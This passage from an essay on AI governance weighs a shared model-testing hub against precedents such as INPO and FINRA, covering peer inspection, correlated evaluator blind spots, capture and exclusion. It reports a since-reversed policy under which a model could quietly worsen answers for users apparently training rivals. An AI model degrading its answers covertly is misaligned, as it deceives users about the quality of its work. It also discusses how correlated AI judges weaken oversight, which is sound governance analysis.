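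A hub would find it hardest to compete on pay. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's inspection body, compares its salaries with the industry's and offers similar pay. It can afford to because plant operators fund it and public pay limits don't apply, according to the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $250,000 per employee for all expenses, which is half the top salary METR now advertises.

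Developers also pay their staff in shares. A testing hub could not do the same without giving its staff a financial interest in the models they test, but it could promise a large cash payment to specialists who stay for several years. Some specialists would accept less money for the chance to see inside every leading developer, but a hub that relied on this would struggle to keep staff with families or expensive mortgages.

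A hub could get around the pay problem by borrowing staff from developers that keep paying them. But these secondees would also keep their shares and expect to return to their old jobs, which would give them reasons to be kind to their own company and harsh on its rivals. Those conflicts of interest matter less in research on public models or in test design, so a testing hub could borrow people for those tasks and leave verdicts on particular models to permanent staff.

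### Inspections by peers

The nuclear industry also staffs inspections with people borrowed from competing companies. After part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards. Most of its board members are chief executives of the companies it inspects.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of around 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other operators who join for a single inspection. Nobody may inspect their own company. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. On site, it watches how people work, including how operators handle simulated emergencies. It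 avoids checklists because they could encourage plants to do the minimum. INPO shares useful lessons with the rest of the industry after removing the plant's name.

A hub that borrows inspectors needs fewer permanent ones. Suppose an AI hub inspected five developers twice a year with teams of 20, and each of its own inspectors could do 4.5 inspections a year, about the average at INPO. Ten inspections would require 200 team places, so a hub that used only its own people would need about 44 inspectors. With INPO's mix of permanent and borrowed staff, it would need 15 permanent inspectors, 15 people on long loans and about 67 short visits by other developers' employees.

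Those visits are the hardest part to copy. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said that nuclear operators, unlike companies in other industries that have considered the model, use nearly identical technology and have few commercial secrets to protect. They also compete less, because most sell electricity in their own region. Engineers who visit another company's reactor learn little that could help their own company win customers from it, but a visitor from Google could learn a great deal at OpenAI. An AI hub could limit rivals' employees to subjects such as the security of model weights or preparation for emergencies, and send its own staff to examine models and training.

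### Ratings in front of other chief executives

After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president meets the operators' chief executives in private and reads out every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. Later, at a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

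The meeting forces people with money and authority to pay attention. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Other chief executives may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, because they know a serious accident anywhere would damage the whole industry.

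If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The final step is to suspend the company's membership, which INPO had never done as of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their opening until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

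This pressure can be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept at work. INPO helped get the company's leaders dismissed, but only in 1988, after the plant had shut down. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time, so a hub would need to take a complaint to a member's board within days or weeks.

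Reading out grades could also backfire among AI developers. A utility gained no customers when another region's plant got a bad grade, but a frontier developer might use a rival's poor result to win a contract. Members would then have a reason to hide faults from inspectors. The hub could show chief executives only the grades for measures that don't reveal an upcoming product. It could also forbid members to use the grades in marketing, as INPO does with the information it provides.

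### The insurer and the regulator

INPO has no legal authority over the companies it inspects, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found. Part of its influence comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by plant operators that covers damage and interruptions at their plants. NEIL is allowed to see INPO's ratings and charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. It also requires operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No operator had tried the second option when the Deepwater Horizon commission reported. The commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing coverage from any member that left INPO.

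US law gives operators another reason to care about each other's plants, because it makes them share the cost of a severe accident at any one plant. The blogger Devanney points out that this in effect makes them one another's insurers. AI developers have no such arrangement, so they would not automatically share the cost of a disaster caused by a rival's model.

Insurance alone would probably not control the worst AI risks. Mark Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that private nuclear insurers provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that the government insures losses above that. Insurers have also struggled to judge digital risks. They have reduced cyberattacks on their customers mainly by insisting on basic precautions, such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software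 updates. An AI insurer could require members to protect their model weights and submit to inspection by the hub. But a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might go without a $500 million policy if the conditions were inconvenient.

INPO is backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, does its own inspections and enforces federal rules. INPO aims for a higher standard than the law requires and keeps individual plants' reports private. But it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and it must make sure the NRC learns of any defect that operators are legally required to report. An operator that ignores its peers can therefore expect to hear from the NRC.

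The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such regulator behind it. An AI hub could imitate INPO's inspections without one, but any member could leave when the inspections became uncomfortable. Large customers could partly substitute for a regulator by buying only from members. A government could do the same through its own contracts, without passing a law on AI safety.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's work

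American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. According to INPO's own figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

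No one knows how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American plant operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. Over the same years, the accident frightened managers and led to stricter regulation, operators gained experience, and some replaced old steam generators. Several of these changes would have improved the figures even without peer inspections.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed account of this transformation, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effect on the industry and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. These accounts make it plausible that INPO helped, but the model's result depends on its assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

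INPO also failed to prevent a serious lapse at a member's plant. In 2002 it warned the whole industry about corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it blamed on a poor safety culture there. Peer inspectors may share their hosts' habits and overlook the same things, so an AI hub that borrowed most of its inspectors from developers would still need some who had never worked for a developer.

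### The startups outside INPO

INPO's near-universal membership may not last. In April 2026, Camacho reported that of nine companies in the US government's pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The supplier programme is looser than full membership, which is for companies that run or build plants.

Timing may explain part of the shortfall. Many would-be developers have only designs, and some of the startups said they might join later. Oklo hoped to join that year. INPO's supplier programme already included 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had confidentiality agreements with another seven companies. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

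But newcomers also have less reason to join. They did not live through Three Mile Island, they have not yet seen INPO's methods save them money, and investors question any cost that doesn't help the business. INPO also designed its inspections for large conventional reactors. A hub founded by today's frontier developers could struggle in the same way to recruit a company that enters the field in 2028, builds a different kind of model and wasn't around for the attack on Hugging Face. Newcomers might be more willing to join if they helped write the inspection rules, and INPO has invited them onto an advisory committee for this purpose.

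### FINRA's compulsory membership

American brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities for the public. FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation for more than 3,000 firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA examines its members and can fine them, order them to compensate customers, suspend them or bar them permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. It must approve major rule changes after a public consultation, which usually takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

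Thomas would copy most of this for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organisation, with a board seat for each member and additional independent directors. Members' fees would pay for staff at market rates, and employees seconded from developers would help write the technical rules for audits.

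In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the organisation can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organisation did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

Compulsory membership would solve the problem INPO has with startups, and rules with the force of law would protect members from the competition-law claims they might face over a private agreement. But FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen. If 3,000 firms split FINRA's costs equally, each would provide about 0.03% of the budget, whereas five equal members of an AI body would each provide 20% and have a board seat. Thomas acknowledges that so few members would concentrate power, and proposes strong independent directors,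 whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. But an agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

The table lists what an AI hub would need in order to copy each institution. The last column is an inference from how those institutions work.

| Institution | Who pays | Why members comply | What an AI hub would need |
|---|---|---|---|
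| SEMATECH | Members and, until 1996, the federal government | They want the research results | A research programme that members value, and career rewards for secondees |
| INPO | Plant operators, by number of sites and reactors | Peer pressure, insurance and a regulator | Limits on what visiting rivals see, an insurer or large customers that insist on membership, and a regulator to act on serious faults |
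| FINRA | Brokerage firms | They cannot trade without membership, and FINRA can fine or bar them | A law that makes membership compulsory, a supervising agency and a route of appeal |

SEMATECH's methods suit a research hub, which seldom has to make members do anything they dislike. A testing hub does have to, so it would need methods closer to those of INPO or FINRA.

### The dispute over self-regulation

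Defenders of self-regulation point first to the shortage of experts. Governments often can't match private salaries, and rules written by outsiders may be out of date before they take effect. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary industry bodies can make frontier AI safer by drawing on developers' expertise. Peers can also be more demanding than officials. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

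Critics fear that the government will then do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published in 1996 by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, made this charge and quoted an NRC official as saying in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The NRC now plans to reduce its plant inspections, and Nieh has defended this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. An AI hub with a good reputation could give Congress a similar excuse to postpone legislation.

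Voluntary schemes without a strong regulator have failed badly in other industries. From 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the risk of falling house prices, and its chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed". American electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing coal ash after resisting regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The Deepwater Horizon commission, which gives both examples in *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

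Thomas argues that competition makes voluntary promises especially weak in AI. The main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying it made little sense to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. A voluntary hub could reduce this pressure only while every serious competitor stayed in it. Compulsory membership removes that weakness but doesn't guarantee good supervision, as FINRA's history shows. Bernie Madoff's fraud went undetected for years among thousands of brokers, and FINRA created a whistleblower office afterwards.

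The two sides also disagree about secrecy. INPO's defenders believe that operators speak frankly because their grades stay private, but privacy also keeps the public from learning which plants are the worst. An AI hub could keep inspection details confidential but publicly name any member that missed a deadline to fix a serious fault. If no regulator or insurer backed the hub, naming members would be one of the few penalties it could impose.

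## What can go wrong when everyone depends on one hub

A hub with capable staff, steady funding and cooperative members could still overlook the same flaw in every model it tested. Its sponsor could close it or change its mission. It could become too dependent on the companies it examines, or its rules could favor those companies and shut out smaller ones. The cases below come from smaller institutions, and the figures in the first example are invented.

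### Shared blind spots

Suppose a strong hub misses 20% of the serious flaws in the models it tests, and the alternative is three weaker teams that each miss 40%. All three teams test every model, and the developer learns of a flaw if any one of them finds it.

1. If the teams' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.
2. Real teams read the same papers and use similar software. Suppose that with probability *c* the three succeed or fail together. In those cases they do no better than one team and miss 40%.
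3. Their joint miss rate is then (1 − *c*) × 0.064 + *c* × 0.4 = 0.064 + 0.336*c*.
4. This equals the hub's 20% when *c* is 0.136 ÷ 0.336, or about 0.40. Above that, the single hub finds more flaws.

| Probability that the teams succeed or fail together | Flaws that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 13.1% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% |
| 0.6 | 26.6% |
| 1 | 40% |

Three separate teams also use three times the staff time. If the hub used that time to have three groups of its own staff check the same model, it would miss 0.008 + 0.192*c* of the flaws. Colleagues probably think alike, so *c* might be as high as 0.8 inside the hub, which gives a miss rate of 16%. The separate teams would miss fewer flaws only if their own *c* was below about 0.29.

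The three teams' advantage also depends on the developer acting on flaws that only one team reports. If a developer could ignore any finding that a second team had not confirmed, the teams would miss 35% of flaws even with *c* at zero. But acting on every report means investigating more false alarms.

No published estimate of *c* exists for human teams that test AI models. In this example, *c* equals the correlation between two teams' misses, so an outside group could estimate it by giving both teams models with the same planted faults. The 20 planted faults a year suggested earlier for checking a hub would leave a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, which is too wide for a useful estimate. About 100 planted faults would halve that margin.

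There is more evidence about AI models, which do a growing share of the testing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. With *c* at 0.74, the three weaker teams would miss 31% of flaws. That probably overstates the problem, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas a flaw in a model is already present when testers look for it.

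Using models from several companies may help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges, which are models that choose the better of two answers, shared errors about as much when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A hub that gave one task to three developers' models could still learn from their disagreements but would not notice the mistakes they all made.

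The remedy is to have different teams check models using different methods. One team could question a model, another could study its internal computations and a third could read its training records. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange gives some reason to expect this to work, since OpenAI valued the unusual scenarios Anthropic's staff had thought of.

### Closure and change of purpose

A host can shut down an institution that still has money, as Oxford University did with its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and it did early research on the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike a shared hub, it did not test models for developers, but it had willing donors and an international reputation when it closed.

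The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the closing statement on FHI's website, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. FHI had lost much of its ability to work before it closed. During the freeze it lost lead researchers and most of a promising group of junior ones, according to an account in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*.

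Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* attributes the breakdown to both sides. FHI's staff complained that one small grant had taken 308 emails to reach their account. They also had to abandon an expansion of their Covid-19 forecasts that a donor had offered to fund, because the university could not easily accept money for outside software engineers. But FHI irritated the faculty by ignoring minor rules, and a senior colleague who resigned in 2021 told Bostrom he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has not explained its decision in any detail.

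A hub inside a university or a ministry could lose its staff in the same way. It would be safer as a separate legal body with its own employees and funds. The Decoder notes that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at FHI, had already become independent and outlived FHI.

The US AI Safety Institute survived but received different instructions. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025, less than two years after the Biden administration announced the institute, that the Commerce Department was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The department made the centre industry's main contact in government and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.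 It also told the centre to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

People disagreed about how much had changed. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), the source of the endowment proposal described earlier, describes the old institute as dismantled and its mission as changed from safety to deregulation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), an advocacy group's response from the time, presents the change as a new name for the same core mission. The testing record supports MacKenzie's view up to the spring of 2026. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

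Events in 2026 did more to limit the centre's usefulness. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, although testing continued, according to Transformer. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

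Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would do this, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, five times what the bill provides, according to the same article. But a law that guaranteed only the centre's existence would not have prevented the dismissal or the silence. It would also need to protect the director from removal without cause and require publication.

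Wallsten would protect the endowed institute by keeping it freestanding and away from political capitals, and by funding it with money that donors could not take back. Its 14 or so scholars would study companies' incentives and the effects of regulation, which requires no access to developers' models. A testing hub with the same protections would still depend on developers for that access.

### Capture

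Members could capture a hub, making it serve their interests, without bribing anyone. The hub's managers may soften a report because they need a member's money or access to its next model, and the hub's staff may do so because they hope to work for that member one day.

Developers can already limit an evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator, as the Associated Press points out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that embedding assessors inside developers makes it normal to evaluate on the developers' terms. They work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in who gets this work, but the terms of OpenAI's contracts support their main point.

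#### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Safety groups may soon receive money from a developer's owners and employees instead of from the developer. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at $37.8 billion. By June the valuation was $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), which would make the pledges worth about $96 billion if the founders' stakes had stayed the same.

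The Next Web cites an estimate that Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Employing the 100 specialists in the earlier endowment example would cost $50 million, less than 0.2% of that sum. So even if nearly all the money went to global health and other causes, the rest could be much more than safety groups receive from anyone else.

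The donors could influence the field without asking for anything, because people tend to give to work they find sensible. Anthropic's employees may well support groups whose evaluations fit the company's safety policy, while campaigners for a pause in AI development are unlikely to receive much, according to Transformer. The evaluation groups would then grow faster, even if every report they wrote was honest. Many of these groups' staff also share a worldview with people at Anthropic, so both could overlook the same things.

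Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. METR, which takes no payment from developers, also refuses donations from their executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. But Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers, and several safety nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff.

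Most of these gifts have yet to arrive, and there is no known case of a donation changing a safety finding. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the budgets of groups that favour binding limits on developers with those of groups that don't. A widening gap in favour of groups that don't would suggest an effect, though donors might simply think those groups did better work.

#### Later jobs

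Staff also move from safety organisations to developers. If a hub's specialists see colleagues leave for much better-paid jobs at its members, they have a reason not to offend those members. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes leaving one of the largest funders of AI safety work after more than six years to help design Claude's character. Such a move doesn't show that anyone favoured the new employer beforehand.

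#### Remedies for capture

Besides cooling-off periods, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public register of conflicts of interest and limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they examine. Those limits would stop a hub from building a safeguard for a fee and then judging it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. Strict rules would exclude some of the best candidates, but disclosure alone would not change the experts' incentives.

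Having several funders helps only if their interests differ. Wallsten argues that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus, and gives the example of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. It built a useful database of AI incidents but seldom produces work that makes its funders uncomfortable. If five frontier developers paid equal shares, a hub would have five sources of income, but all five developers would have similar reasons to dislike an alarming report.

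The law can make access depend less on developers' goodwill. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official designation, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. Mandatory audits still leave room for capture if each developer can pick its auditor, because lenient auditors will get more work.

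### Exclusion

Safety rules can shut out small developers without mentioning them. Preparing a model for testing requires documents, secure access and staff to answer questions, and much of this costs the same for a small company as for a large one. If preparation cost $2 million per model, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of its revenue preparing for one test, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. Small developers could also wait longer for tests if the hub gave its largest members priority.

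Open-source developers have a further problem because other people modify their models after release. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit each finding to the version and use they examined, and reassess a model after substantial changes. This makes sense because someone can remove a model's safeguards. But if every company that adapted an open model needed a new assessment, few could afford to adapt one, and the original developer could do nothing about it.

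A shared body can also admit smaller participants and still leave control with the larger ones. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found a similar division of work in all three published joint exercises by the international network of such institutes, with the leaders also running the models. These findings show that an institute's participation may reveal little about who controls the results, though they don't prove that Kenya could not have run the test itself.

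In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues more broadly against concentrating control of AI for the sake of safety. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on the best models and what they may study. One example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

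In Konwinski's view, safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes in the open. That works for software bugs that a developer can patch, but less well for a model that can help make a weapon, because nobody can recall copies of its weights once they are public. Konwinski's alternative is a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. It would give more people a say but need many of the same specialists as a hub.

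Exemptions for weaker models and fees based on revenue would reduce the cost to small developers. They wouldn't help a company whose model had just crossed the threshold, so the hub could also lend newcomers staff to help prepare their first submission. To avoid Kenya's position, smaller members would need the means to rerun tests themselves and the right to publish the results.

### What the alternatives cost

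Every way of reducing dependence on one hub uses specialists who could be testing something else. The earlier queue example, in which three pooled teams had an average wait of 1.1 months, gives a rough idea of how this would affect waiting times.

| Arrangement with the same three teams | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One hub | 1.1 months |
| One hub, with teams changing developer every two years | 1.9 months |
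| One hub, with a different team retesting one model in ten | 2.2 months |
| Two hubs that divide the models between them | 2.5 months |
| One hub, with teams changing developer every year | About 4 months |
| Two hubs that both test every model | Grows without limit |

**Rotating assignments.** A team that always examines the same developer may become too friendly with it or stop noticing its habits. To prevent this in financial auditing, the United States requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to step down after five years. If a safety team finishes about ten jobs a year and its first three at a new developer take 50% longer, changing developers every year makes the average job 15% longer, which cancels nearly all the benefit of pooling. Changing every two years adds much less time, and changing one team member at a time would probably add even less.

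**Public test methods.** Publishing a test is the easiest way to protect against a hub's closure, because outsiders can repeat the test without designing their own. But developers can train a model to pass a published test, and if they all adopt the same one, they will all overlook the same problems. A hub could keep some questions secret, as Hassabis proposes, but somebody would have to keep writing new ones. Even with a published test, outsiders would need computing power and access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but did not control such resources were at most partly independent.

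If the hub closed suddenly, only the safety staff inside each developer could test new models right away. They know the systems and can object while a model is still in training, but they answer to the company that wants to release it, so they can't replace an outside evaluation. If five developers each kept four experienced testers as a backup, they would need 20 people, equal to a fifth of the technical staff at the three evaluators in the 2025 census.

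The best argument for a second hub comes from 2026, when the American centre could not publish but Britain's AI Security Institute carried on. The British institute answered to another government, so the White House could not silence both. Transformer reports that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Part of that difference may be because the British institute also has far more money and staff.

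Splitting the models between two hubs would protect against one of them closing, but not against blind spots, since only one hub would examine each model. It would also lose part of the benefit of pooling. If both hubs tested every model, they would need twice as many specialists to keep the wait at 1.1 months. If developers could choose between them, the hubs might compete by being lenient, so an outside body should assign the work.

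As long as specialists are scarce, a small second hub could retest only a sample of models, chosen without warning, and focus on dangers where a missed problem would do the most harm, such as biological weapons. It should have a different funder and write its own tests, because reusing the first hub's tests would mostly repeat the same mistakes.
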